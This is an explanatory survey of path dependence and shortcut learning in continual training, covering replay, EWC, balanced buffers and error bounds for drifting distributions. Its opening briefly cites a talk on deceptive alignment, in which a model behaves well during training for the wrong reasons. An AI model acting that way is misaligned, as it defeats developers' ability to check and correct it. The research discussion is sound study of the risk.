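Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have debated the more general question of how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training, which they call path dependence. When path dependence is high, learning one feature early removes the error that would have led the model to learn another, so the order of learning affects the result. When it is low, training reaches much the same solution regardless of those details, perhaps because a better solution emerges late and replaces the earlier one.

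With high path dependence, a developer could inspect a model halfway through training and expect the findings to hold for the finished one, and an early correction would last. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures might get models that behave differently. With low path dependence, early checks and corrections are less useful, but one could predict the outcome from which solutions training favours, without following each step. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers the risk that a model behaves well during training for the wrong reasons. It analyses both scenarios separately, on the grounds that researchers understand too little about which solutions training favours to choose between them.

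One objection is that training is too reproducible for the path to matter much. Different teams train similar networks from different random weights and get similar results. At about the same point in training, language models of many sizes also develop induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns in a text.

One reply to this objection is that almost all random starts might lead to the same solution, while a simple, deliberate change early in training leads to another. In the example given, a small network was trained on artificial data with a penalty on the size of its weights for about 100 steps, then without the penalty. Its decision boundary differed from that of a network that had never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The objector accepted that this could happen but would not call it path dependence, because the path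 makes no difference across the runs that normal training produces.

Others in the debate doubted that one answer applies to all of machine learning. Some training processes may depend heavily on the path and others hardly at all. The answer may also depend on what one measures, because the final loss can be nearly the same in every run while the internal features vary more. The physics conference abstract *Same features, different encodings* compares networks that learned steadily with networks that "grokked", meaning that they generalised only long after fitting their training data. The tasks were modular addition, handwritten digits and a model of magnetism. Going by the title, the two groups learned the same features but encoded them differently.

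For repeated retraining, the reply is stronger than the objection. The first round's data affect every network that starts training on them, whatever its random seed, so their effect is like that of the early penalty rather than random variation. In the watermark example, the first shortcut would keep a weight of ½ in every one of a hundred runs. If the order of the rounds were reversed, a different shortcut would keep that weight.

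## Learning distributions one after another and learning them together

In the watermark example, a linear model trained on four rounds in sequence gave the core feature a weight of 0.94, while a model fitted to all four rounds at once gave it 0.80. By that measure, training in sequence did no harm. Neural networks have usually done worse when trained in sequence than when trained on everything at once, in one case even when all the old data remained available.

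### A new shortcut in every round

Lesort tested networks on a sequence much like the watermark example. He merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two: means of transport (airplanes, cars, trucks, ships and horses) and everything else (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). For each of ten tasks, he picked two colours at random, one per class, and placed a 2×2-pixel square of the class's colour somewhere in each image. The photographs were the same in every task, so the core features never changed. The test images had no squares.

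He varied the share of training images with a square from 25% to 100% and called this share the correlation. A square, when present, never contradicts the label. The ordinary correlation between a colour and its class is 0.77 when 75% of the images have a square, 0.58 at 50% and 0.38 at 25%.

A network trained on one task with squares on every training image was almost perfect on test images with squares and close to random guessing on images without them. Over the ten tasks, the methods averaged less than 70% accuracy on the clean test images. A network trained on photographs without squares reached 96.73%.

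The methods included plain fine-tuning (a warm start on the newest data only), replay with 100 stored images per class, and five methods designed to find invariant predictors. Three of these five beat fine-tuning and replay when every image had a square, but fine-tuning and replay did best when 75% or fewer had one. This makes sense because even at 75%, a quarter of the images in every task have no square, and the network keeps making errors on them until it learns something about the objects.

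The networks were also unstable. Lesort measured test accuracy after every epoch and found that, even with squares on every image, networks trained with fine-tuning or replay reached a good solution at some point in the sequence and then lost it. Because the final accuracy depended so much on when training stopped, he reported the average of the accuracies measured after each task.

A likely explanation is that a new task removes the old colours, so the error rises again and pushes the network towards both the objects and the new colours. Once the network can classify every training image by the new colours, the loss is close to zero whether or not it also uses the objects, and the data don't stop it from drifting between solutions that use them and solutions that don't. Replay doesn't help here, because the stored images also have squares that predict their labels perfectly.

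Pretraining on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, largely solved the problem, because a pretrained network already represents objects and can ignore small squares. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network relies on more features, made no difference.

The network that reached 96.73% had no squares in its data, so the gap combines the effect of the shortcuts with the effect of learning the tasks one after another. Separating these effects would require a network trained on all ten coloured tasks at once.

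Lesort came closer to isolating the effect of learning tasks in sequence with a second experiment, which ruled out forgetting. He split each of four image collections into five tasks with different classes, kept a pretrained network frozen, and trained a separate linear classifier for each task, which he then froze too. Accuracy was high when he used only the classifier for the task an image came from, and much lower when he used all the classifiers together to pick from all the classes. A classifier that only compares an image with the average of each class lost much less accuracy, so the larger number of classes cannot explain the whole drop. Correcting for differences in the size of the classifiers' weights didn't eliminate the drop either. He concluded that the classifiers had relied on local spurious features, which separate the classes within one task but not across tasks.

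### The same data, together and in sequence

In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) compared joint and sequential training. Their dataset, ConCon, consists of computer-generated images of four objects that vary in shape, size, material and colour. An image is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube (rule g). Each of the three tasks adds its own shortcut: a blue object (c₁), a metal object (c₂) or a large object (c₃).

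The dataset has two versions. In the strict version, every positive image in task t satisfies both g and cₜ and every negative image satisfies neither, while the other two shortcuts can appear anywhere. In the disjoint version, a shortcut appears only in the positive images of its own task. A rule r that classifies all three tasks correctly must then satisfy the following conditions, where the arrow means "implies":

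strict: g and (c₁ or c₂ or c₃) ⟹ r ⟹ g or (c₁ and c₂ and c₃)

disjoint: g and exactly one of c₁, c₂, c₃ ⟹ r ⟹ g or c₁ or c₂ or c₃

In the disjoint version, "c₁ or c₂ or c₃" satisfies these conditions without involving spheres or cubes. The strict version excludes that rule, because a negative image in task 1 may well contain a metal object. But the strict version doesn't force the network to learn g, since "g, or all three shortcuts at once" also fits. If the attributes are independent and equally common, about 36% of random images contain all three shortcuts, so this rule would make many mistakes on new images, though it is more complicated than g.

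Busch and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, in several ways and tested it on neutral images, in which only g determines the label. Half of these images were positive. The table gives accuracy in percent after all three tasks.

| Training | Strict: task 1 | Strict: neutral images | Disjoint: task 1 | Disjoint: neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 98.2 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
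| In sequence, keeping all earlier data | 85.9 | 72.6 | 100.0 | 49.9 |
| In sequence, replaying from 100 stored images | 54.6 | 51.0 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| In sequence, newest data only | 49.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 |

On the disjoint version, replay prevented forgetting completely, but the networks still did no better than guessing on neutral images. They labelled almost all neutral images positive, as the rule "c₁ or c₂ or c₃" would, because about 99.8% of random images contain at least one of the three shortcuts.

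On the strict version, joint training came close to the 97.0% that the network reached when trained on neutral images. Training in sequence on the same images, with all earlier data kept, ended 23 points lower. The sequentially trained network had overfitted. It classified 99.7% of its training images correctly, but it did worse on new images from the three tasks as well.

The shortcuts may not cause the whole gap. Ash and Adams found that a warm start reduced accuracy even when no correlation had changed, though only by 4.5 points. Training in sequence on three batches of neutral images would show how much of the loss occurs without shortcuts. The order of training mattered much less for another model that Busch and colleagues tested, which first extracts a list of objects and their properties. On the strict version, it scored 70.8% on neutral images after joint training and 69.9% after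 sequential training with all the data.

### Bias that moves forward and backward

In ConCon, each shortcut predicts the label perfectly within its own task. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2024) varies the strength of a shortcut in one task and measures the effect on the others. In its main dataset, each task has ten classes of photographs, half of them mostly in colour and half mostly in greyscale. The shortcut has seven levels of strength, numbered 0 to 6, which set the share of a class's images that are in its usual format. The shares run from 50% to 99% and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At level 0 the share is 50%, so colour carries no information about the class.

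Their measure of reliance on the shortcut is the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR). It takes the test images that the network classifies correctly, switches each from colour to greyscale or back, and counts the share that the network now gets wrong:

BMR = (correct images that become wrong after the switch) / (all correct images).

Forward transfer is the effect of an earlier task's shortcut on a later task. Lee and colleagues trained networks on a first task at level 0 or level 6, and then on a second task at level 0. After plain fine-tuning, the BMR on the second task was 11.5% when the first task was biased and 10.7% when it was not. The linear theory would predict a small difference, because the second task contains both formats in every class.

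The difference in BMR was larger for methods that protect old knowledge, and it mostly grew with the strength of the protection. To compare methods, the researchers took each method's forgetting, which is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, and subtracted how far the method fell short of plain fine-tuning when it learned each task. A lower result means that a method favours old knowledge over new learning. Accuracy on the second task was similar whether or not the first had been biased, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference in BMR.

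In backward transfer, the opposite case, a biased second task makes a network rely on colour in the first. This effect was strongest for plain fine-tuning and increased with how readily a method learned. Changing how readily a method learns therefore reduces one kind of transfer and increases the other. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, had no backward transfer because it never changes its predictions on old tasks, but it did have forward transfer.

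A bias in the first of ten tasks was still measurable in the tenth, although the other nine were unbiased. In sequences of five tasks, the BMR on the last task rose with the number of biased tasks before it. Different biases also accumulated. When sex predicted age in the first face dataset and smiling predicted it in the second, the network relied more on both in an unbiased third dataset.

A bias doesn't always survive plain fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the paper, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), Lee, Jung and Moon found that the link between sex and age disappeared after fine-tuning on an unbiased second task. Salman and colleagues found that a bias between the same two attributes survived fine-tuning, but they measured sensitivity to sex differently. Neither paper tested a reversal. The levels stop at 50%, so the shortcut in these experiments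 can lose its correlation with the label but not reverse it.

### Why protecting old weights protects shortcuts

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the methods in these comparisons, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − old wᵢ)².

Here Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i on the old data, the sensitivity measure that Achille and colleagues tracked. Lesort points out that when a network has relied on a shortcut, the weights that carry it have high Fisher information, so the penalty holds them in place. The penalty depends only on the old data and doesn't distinguish correlations that will last from those that won't. In the earlier model with features C and S, both weights have the same Fisher information after round 1, about 0.043.

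The earlier model that uses only S shows how strong the effect can be. After round 1 its weight is 2.94 and the Fisher information is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. In round 4, where S agrees with the label 10% of the time, training with the penalty ends where

σ(w) − 0.10 + λ · 0.0475 · (w − 2.94) = 0.

If λ is greater than about 2.9, the solution is positive, so the model still follows S in its old direction and is wrong 90% of the time, however long it trains. Without the penalty, the model would learn to reverse S and be right 90% of the time.

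Other methods reject any update that would increase the loss on old data. That rule blocks the same correction, since a model that stops following S must do worse on data from round 1. Lesort therefore argues that forgetting is sometimes useful, and that a network may have to temporarily increase its loss on old tasks to reach a more general solution.

### How new data overwrite a feature

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting feature by feature. In their simplified network, the feature-reader model, feature i has a strength fᵢ in the input and a direction φᵢ in the hidden layer. A reader w turns the hidden layer into a prediction:

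prediction = w · (f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …).

Let βᵢ be the average of y·fᵢ, which measures how well the feature predicts the label, and let γᵢ = w·φᵢ, which measures how much the reader relies on it. Under the squared loss, a training step with learning rate η changes the feature's direction by

η · (βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ · average of fᵢfⱼ) · w.

The term in brackets is zero if the feature never occurs in the new data. As an example of the other cases, suppose a watermark appears on half the pictures, no other feature occurs alongside it, and in round 1, 95% of the pictures with the watermark had the label +1. After training on round 1, γ is 0.9.

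| Watermark in the new round | β | Term in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with +1 95% of the time | 0.45 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 |
| Goes with +1 50% of the time | 0 | −0.45 |
| Goes with +1 10% of the time | −0.40 | −0.85 |

This agrees with the linear theory of the watermark example. Masip and colleagues call shared features with conflicting contributions the worst case for forgetting. For a developer who wants to get rid of a shortcut, it is the best case. (The example uses one reader throughout, as in retraining on the same label, while their main analysis gives each task its own.)

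Weight decay changes the second row because it also shrinks features that are absent from the new data. It would slowly weaken an old watermark, but also a core feature that was missing for a few rounds.

Training can damage a feature in several ways. Its direction can shrink, which the researchers call fading, or turn towards another feature's direction, so that the two are harder to tell apart. They measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by

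Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)².

For two features of equal length, C is 1 if they are at right angles and 0.8 if they are 60 degrees apart. The feature can also remain while the reader no longer matches its direction. Retraining the reader can fix this mismatch, but no later layer can restore a feature that has vanished.

In experiments with the model, forgetting was worst when old features stayed active but became uninformative. It also increased with the number of readers and layers. The researchers then trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in sequence, and used a second network to estimate its features. The most important features of each task mainly faded. Rebuilding the readers restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others. The researchers call this case study preliminary, partly because estimates of a network's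 features vary with the settings of the tool used to estimate them.

### What replay can and cannot preserve

Replay changes the data instead of restricting the weights. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, replaying every old example gives the same model as joint training. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) proved that a neural network can forget a task even when all its data remain in the training set.

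In their model, each input has two parts. For task m, the first part is αₘ·y·vₘ, where vₘ is the direction of the task's feature, αₘ is its strength and y is the label. The second part is random noise at right angles to all the features. A(p,k) is the overlap between the features of tasks p and k, which is 1 if the features are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron outputs the cube of its weighted input. At each stage, the network starts from the previous stage's weights and trains on all the data so far.

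The results depend on how much signal all the tasks up to m contribute to task k, relative to the noise:

Q = [α₁³·A(1,k) + … + αₘ³·A(m,k)] / (σ√d)³,

where σ is the noise level and d the number of dimensions. The theorems assume that d is large, that the initial weights are small, and that the numbers of neurons and examples grow only as powers of log d. Within ranges of Q that the theorems specify, four things can happen:

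- The network fails on task k at first and keeps failing, because later tasks add too little signal.
- It fails at first and later succeeds, because later tasks share the feature.
- It learns task k and later falls to nearly random guessing, despite full replay.
- It learns task k and retains it.

In the proof, learning the features competes with memorising the noise in individual training examples. A network that memorises can fit all the replayed data and still fail on new examples. Because the strengths are cubed, a feature that is twice as strong in one task contributes as much as one of normal strength shared by eight tasks. This gives strong shortcuts an advantage over weaker core features, at least in this kind of network.

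The printed conditions for forgetting and retention overlap, because the threshold for retention includes the size of the initial weights, which shrinks towards zero as d grows. The theorem guarantees only that suitable stopping times exist, so where the conditions overlap, forgetting and retention would have to occur at different times. The model assumes that A(p,k) is never negative, which excludes a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses.

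In a simulation with three almost unrelated tasks, the network learned the first task and then forgot it under full replay. Greater overlap between the tasks reduced forgetting. In other simulations, training first on the task with the strongest signal helped the weaker tasks, but only when overlap was moderate or high.

### Balanced buffers

Most systems can store only a small part of their old data. The usual method is reservoir sampling, which gives every past example the same chance of being kept in the buffer. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues argue in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (2025) that such a buffer mostly contains examples that agree with the shortcut. If a buffer of 1,024 examples is divided equally among eight tasks and the shortcut is right 95% of the time, each task has 128 stored examples, of which only about six contradict the shortcut.

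Lee and colleagues proposed a buffer with equal numbers of images for every combination of class and shortcut value. After ordinary training, they refit only the last layer on this buffer. On the ten tasks with colour and greyscale images, refitting with 2,000 stored images reduced the BMR for every method they tried. LWF in the table penalises changes in the old model's outputs.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | BMR before | BMR after |
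|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWF | 67.8% | 70.8% | 28.3% | 18.0% |
| EWC | 41.1% | 49.8% | 46.2% | 31.9% |
| Replay | 67.9% | 66.3% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

On face images, the same step cut EWC's accuracy gap between men and women from 28.4 to 16.7 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.7%. The method needs a shortcut label on every stored image, so the developer has to know what the shortcut is. It also leaves the lower layers unchanged. On the strict version of ConCon, with a buffer of 100 images, the network reached 49.5% accuracy on neutral images with this method. No image in ConCon's first task contradicts the shortcut, so the buffer cannot be balanced until later tasks include images that do.

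Capitani and colleagues build a balanced buffer without labels for the shortcut. They train on a new task for five epochs, record the loss on each example, divide the range of losses into equal intervals and reserve the same number of places in the buffer for each interval. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have high losses early in training, so they get more places than they would under random selection. The table compares the two ways of filling the buffer, with the rest of the method unchanged. It gives worst-group accuracy averaged over tasks, where a group is one combination of label and shortcut value.

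| Data | Random, 256 places | By loss, 256 places | Random, 1,024 places | By loss, 1,024 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, first set of eight attributes | 14.1% | 36.3% | 17.9% | 57.0% |
| Faces, second set of eight attributes | 18.7% | 51.6% | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Tumours, four hospitals | 41.4% | 79.4% | 55.8% | 80.4% |

The improvement is large, but the tasks have two classes, so 57% in the worst group is only slightly better than guessing. The method also assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature, which did not happen on the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues. Mislabelled images would also have high losses and take up places in the buffer.

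### When replay hides a shortcut

Even a perfectly balanced buffer can't reveal a shortcut if no stored example contradicts it. This happens in the disjoint version of ConCon, where "any shortcut seen so far" fits all the data. It also happens when one shortcut has worked in every round so far, so replay only adds examples that support it.

Replay can even make a model keep relying on a shortcut that no longer predicts the label in new data. Suppose the core feature C agrees with the label 80% of the time, while the shortcut S agrees with the label 90% of the time for nine rounds and 50% of the time in round 10. If replay gives all ten rounds equal shares, S agrees with the label in 86% of the training data, and the best predictor still follows S. On new data, that predictor is right half the time, while C alone would be right 80% of the time.

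If S stays useless and every round keeps an equal share of the training data, the pooled agreement falls to 80% after three such rounds, and C and S then have equal weight. The best predictor follows C from round 13 onward. If half of each round's training data were new, the agreement would be 70% in round 10, and the best predictor would follow C from that round.

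## Error bounds for learning from a drifting distribution

In the last example, replaying nine old rounds kept a model relying on a shortcut that had stopped working. Discarding those rounds would have fixed this but left the model with a tenth of the data. Learning theorists have studied this tradeoff since the early 1990s. They have worked out how much old data a learner should use when the distribution drifts at a known speed, and how much error remains even with that amount.

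### How much old data to keep

Suppose one labelled example arrives at each time step, independently of the others, and the distribution changes a little between steps. The learner trains a classifier on the latest r examples, and the goal is low error on the newest distribution. That error has two sources.

Sampling error arises because r examples give only a rough estimate of each classifier's error rate. A richer class of classifiers makes this worse, since more of its members will fit the sample by luck. The VC dimension ν measures richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that split a line at one point and label either side positive can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points plus, minus, plus, so ν = 2. For linear classifiers with d inputs and a constant term, ν = d + 1. The sampling error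 is of the order of √(ν/r).

Drift error arises because old examples come from the wrong distribution. Let the drift rate Δ be an upper bound on the total variation distance between consecutive distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An example that is r steps old then comes from a distribution at most rΔ away from the newest one. Leaving out constant factors, the two errors add up to

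excess error ≲ √(ν/r) + rΔ,

where the excess error is the classifier's error minus that of the best classifier in the class. The derivative with respect to r is zero when ½·√ν·r^(−3/2) = Δ. Without constants, this gives

r ≈ (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and excess error ≈ (νΔ)^(1/3).

With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, ν/Δ² is a billion, so the best window is about 1,000 examples.

| Examples used, r | Sampling error | Drift error | Sum |
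|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

No window brings the error to zero, however long the learner has been collecting data. Because the error scales with the cube root of the drift rate, the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

Developers usually get their data in batches. If each round brings n examples and the distribution drifts by Δ between rounds, the same calculation gives about (ν/(nΔ²))^(1/3) as the number of recent rounds to keep. With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that is about ten rounds at 100 examples per round, and only the newest round at 100,000.

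*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) recounts the history of the bound. Helmbold and Long first analysed a labelling rule that drifts while the input distribution stays fixed. Bartlett then let the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift. For that case, Long proved that an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3) is achievable. Barve and Long proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate, because for every algorithm some sequence with drift rate Δ produces about this much error, though the error can be much lower on other sequences.

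### Changes that the model class can register

Total variation counts every change in the data, including changes that make no difference to any available model. Mohri and Muñoz Medina replace it with the discrepancy,

disc(P, Q) = the largest |error of h under Q − error of h under P| over all classifiers h in the class.

The discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance, and a learner can estimate it from samples much more easily.

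In the two-feature example, only the shortcut S changes its relation to the label, so the total variation distance between two rounds equals the change in S's agreement rate, which is 0.10 from round 1 to round 2, 0.35 from round 2 to round 3 and 0.40 from round 3 to round 4. The discrepancy equals this distance if the class includes the classifier that follows S, because that classifier's error changes by the same amount. But if every classifier in the class uses only the core feature C, the discrepancy is zero throughout.

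A class can have a discrepancy of zero and still predict poorly. In the earlier example, where the label is the product of A and B and then reverses, consider the class of classifiers that each follow or reverse a single feature. Its discrepancy is 0 because every classifier in it is wrong half the time both before and after the reversal, even though the total variation distance is 1.

A second version of the discrepancy needs no labels. It is the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, in how often the two disagree. Between rounds 1 and 4, disagreement between C and S rises from 23% of inputs to 74%, which gives a discrepancy of 0.51, compared with 0.85 when labels are available. This version cannot detect concept shift if the input distribution stays the same.

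Mohri and Muñoz Medina obtain the same cube-root rate using the discrepancy instead of total variation. Their bound has an extra Δ because they test the classifier, like a deployed model, on the next distribution, from which the learner has seen no samples.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

These results require the learner to know Δ in advance, which it rarely does. With one example per time step, it can't measure the drift at each step either. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) solved this problem in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm works as follows:

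1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. Compute the discrepancy between the newest r examples and the newest 2r examples.
3. If it is at most 4·S(r), where S(r) is an upper bound on the sampling error, double r and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop, and train on the newest r examples.

A small discrepancy means the larger window reduces sampling error without adding much drift error. If the discrepancy is large, sampling error can't explain it, so the distribution must have changed within the last 2r steps, and every longer window would include that change. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to estimate the drift itself.

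Step 2 looks expensive, since it involves a maximum over all classifiers, but ordinary training can compute it. The learner flips the labels of the newest r examples, keeps the labels of the r before them, and finds the classifier with the lowest total error on both halves. Such a classifier is right about the old data and wrong about the new. Suppose the older half comes from round 1 of the two-feature example and the newer half from round 4. Following S gives an error of 0.05 on the older half and 0.10 on the flipped half, and the discrepancy is

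½ − ½·(0.05 + 0.10) = 0.425.

Even if S(r) were as small as 1/√r, the window would need about 90 examples before 0.425 exceeded the threshold. With fewer examples, the test can't distinguish a near-complete reversal of the shortcut from sampling noise.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all windows r, of

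√(ν/r) + (largest discrepancy between the newest distribution and any other in the window) + √(log(log(r + 1)/δ)/r).

The last term is the small extra error from not knowing the drift. The middle term can be much smaller than rΔ. If a shortcut's agreement with the label alternates between 80% and 90%, the distribution moves by 0.10 at every step but is never more than 0.10 from the current one, so the learner can safely use a long window. If there is no drift, the error goes to zero as data accumulate, whereas a window fixed in advance would leave it at (νΔ)^(1/3).

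The proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, so in the earlier example, where that error was 0.1, the guarantee would exceed 1 and be worthless. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error scales, not for estimating its size. The algorithm also has to find the best classifier exactly, which is computationally hard for many classes of classifiers. If it only approximates the discrepancy to within a factor α, the guarantee worsens by a factor of up to about α².

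Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound for any pattern of drift, not just drift at a constant rate. The bound assumes a limit, for every r, on how far the distribution r steps back may be from the newest one. For any algorithm, some sequence of distributions within these limits has a probability of at least 1/8 of producing an error of the same order as the best trade-off.

### Labels without noise

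If the labels contain no noise, a learner can do better. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, by Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), assumes that the input distribution P(X) never changes and that at each step some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. That classifier may change between steps, but two consecutive ones disagree on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. Because P(X) is fixed, every correlation drift is a concept shift.

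Without noise, the sampling error falls as ν/r instead of √(ν/r), ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting ν/r equal to rΔ gives a window of √(ν/Δ) and an error of about √(νΔ). With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the window is about 316 examples and the error about 0.03, compared with 1,000 examples and 0.1 with noise. Helmbold and Long had already proved that this rate is the best possible, up to constants, for linear classifiers and some other classes.

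Hanneke and colleagues also give an adaptive version, which uses the longest window in which some classifier makes only about ν mistakes, again ignoring logarithms. It assumes that a perfect rule would make no mistakes without drift, so every mistake is evidence of drift. The method would fail on the four-round example because C is wrong 20% of the time even without drift.

### Later extensions

The 2023 algorithm requires advance knowledge of how fast the sampling error falls. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement for the simpler task of estimating how often each item in a set occurs, such as each product in an online shop's orders. The new algorithm estimates the sampling error from the data instead of relying on a worst-case formula. It can therefore handle a list of items that changes over time or has no fixed length,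 which the 2023 algorithm couldn't.

Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026) extended the theory to generative models in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift*. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise gradually into data, such as images. In each round, the learner must deploy a model before seeing that round's data. Their method keeps several models trained on stretches of history with different starting points, and shifts weight towards those that fit recent batches best. If the target distribution moves a total distance V over T rounds, the total excess error is at most of order T^(1/3)·V^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors and errors from approximation and fitting. They prove that this rate is optimal.

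One of the drift measures is narrower than the discrepancy. It counts only changes in the difference between two models' errors, so a change that makes every model worse by the same amount doesn't count as drift. This seems right for retraining, where the developer has to choose between models. However, the theory assumes that the learner's choices don't influence later data, which rules out performativity.

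### What the bounds leave open about features

A bound on error doesn't determine which feature a model learns. Suppose the learner has unlimited data from one round and deploys its model in the next. Let h be the model with the lowest error in the old round and h* the one with the lowest error in the new round. Then

new error of h ≤ old error of h + disc ≤ old error of h* + disc ≤ new error of h* + 2·disc.

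In the two-feature example, the discrepancy between rounds 1 and 2 is 0.10 and the lowest error in round 2 is 15%, so the error bound is 35%. A model that follows S has an error of 15% and one that follows C has an error of 20%, both well below the bound. Between rounds 3 and 4, the bound is 90%, which is exactly the error of a model that still follows S in its old direction.

Slow drift leads to the same problem. At 0.0001 per example, S's agreement with the label takes 8,500 examples to fall from 95% to 10%. A learner with a window of about 1,000 examples could stay fairly close to the best possible error throughout by following first S, then C, then the reverse of S. When S's agreement has fallen to 80%, S and C are equally accurate, so a guarantee about current error is no reason to prefer either. The choice matters only if the drift then speeds up. A sudden fall from 80% to 10% would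 lower the accuracy of a model that follows S by 70 points without affecting one that follows C, but the bound assumes that such jumps don't happen.

### When more old data hurts

The window bounds are upper limits. For one simple model, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) calculated the error exactly, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. The label is a number, equal to β·x plus noise in training, where x is a vector of features and β gives each feature's weight. In the test the weights are β̃ instead, while the inputs keep the same distribution. The learner uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights b that minimise

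(average squared error) + λ·‖b‖²,

with λ set to the best value for the training distribution. The results are exact in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed proportion.

Suppose first that all features are independent and have variance 1. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero for everything, and its test error (leaving out noise) is ‖β̃‖². With unlimited data it learns β, and its test error is ‖β − β̃‖². Let κ be the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ the angle between them. The two errors, in units of ‖β‖², are

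no data: κ², unlimited data: 1 − 2κ·cos θ + κ².

The error moves steadily from the first value to the second as data accumulates. More data therefore reduces the error if κ·cos θ is above ½ and increases it if κ·cos θ is below ½, at any noise level. Nguyen and colleagues call these two regimes weak and strong concept shift.

What counts as strong depends on how the weights change:

- If all the weights shrink by the same factor, more data hurts once they are less than half their old size.
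- If some features stop working and the rest stay the same, it hurts once the failed features account for more than half of ‖β‖².
- If some features reverse, the same formula puts the threshold at a quarter of ‖β‖².

By this measure, reversal is twice as harmful as fading. In the strong regime, a model that has learned the old relationship perfectly does worse than one that always predicts the average.

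The results change when features have different variances, because ridge regression needs much more data to learn the weight of a low-variance feature than that of a high-variance one. A calculation that ignores the effect of noise on the fitted weights illustrates this. Ridge regression multiplies the weight of a feature with variance v by v/(v + λ′), where the effective penalty λ′ falls as data accumulate. In this example, half the signal comes from features with variance 1 and half from features with variance 0.1, and one of the two groups stops predicting the label in the test. The table gives the test error as a share of the original signal.

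| Effective penalty λ′ | Low-variance features fail | High-variance features fail |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited data | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A moderate amount of training data is best when the low-variance features become unreliable, because the model has learned the reliable features but not yet the others, and worst when the high-variance features do. Nguyen and colleagues found both patterns in the full model. A background that fills most of a photograph probably behaves like a high-variance feature, so a small training set would not protect against it.

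They then tested the theory by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in the input. When the final question used different weights from the examples, the errors closely matched the formula, and when the shift was strong, longer inputs made predictions worse. In the revised version, Nguyen and colleagues report that transformers trained on features of unequal variance learned to penalise them according to their variance, which removed the hump in the right-hand column.

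A cruder test used images of clothing and handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the low-variance components of the test images so that they no longer correlated with the labels. When few components remained intact, logistic regression was less accurate when trained on more images than when trained on fewer. All these experiments involve one abrupt shift, and they leave gradual drift to future work.

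### Rounds without labels

New inputs are often plentiful while labels are slow or expensive to obtain. In gradual self-training, the current model labels each new round of inputs, and the developer trains the next model on these pseudo-labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed the method in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. On the American school portraits, a network trained on labelled pictures from the earliest years was 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on those later pictures raised this to 77%, and self-training through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%. For handwritten digits that rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees, the three figures were 32%, 33% and 88%.

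Their theorem uses the ramp loss, which is 0 when Y·f is at least 1, 1 when Y·f is negative, and 1 − Y·f in between. It assumes the following:

- The models are linear, with a weight vector no longer than R.
- In every round, some such model has a loss of at most α*.
- Between rounds, each class's inputs move by a distance of at most ρ, where ρ < 1/R.
- The proportions of the two classes never change.
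- The average squared length of an input is at most B².

If the first model has loss α₀ ≥ α* and each of the T later rounds has n unlabelled examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final loss is at most

β^(T+1) · [α₀ + (4BR + √(2·log(2T/δ)))/√n], where β = 2/(1 − ρR).

Here β is a number, unrelated to the weights above. Since β is at least 2, the bound after ten rounds is at least 2,048 times the starting loss. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where the loss does grow exponentially, so a better bound for this method requires different assumptions.

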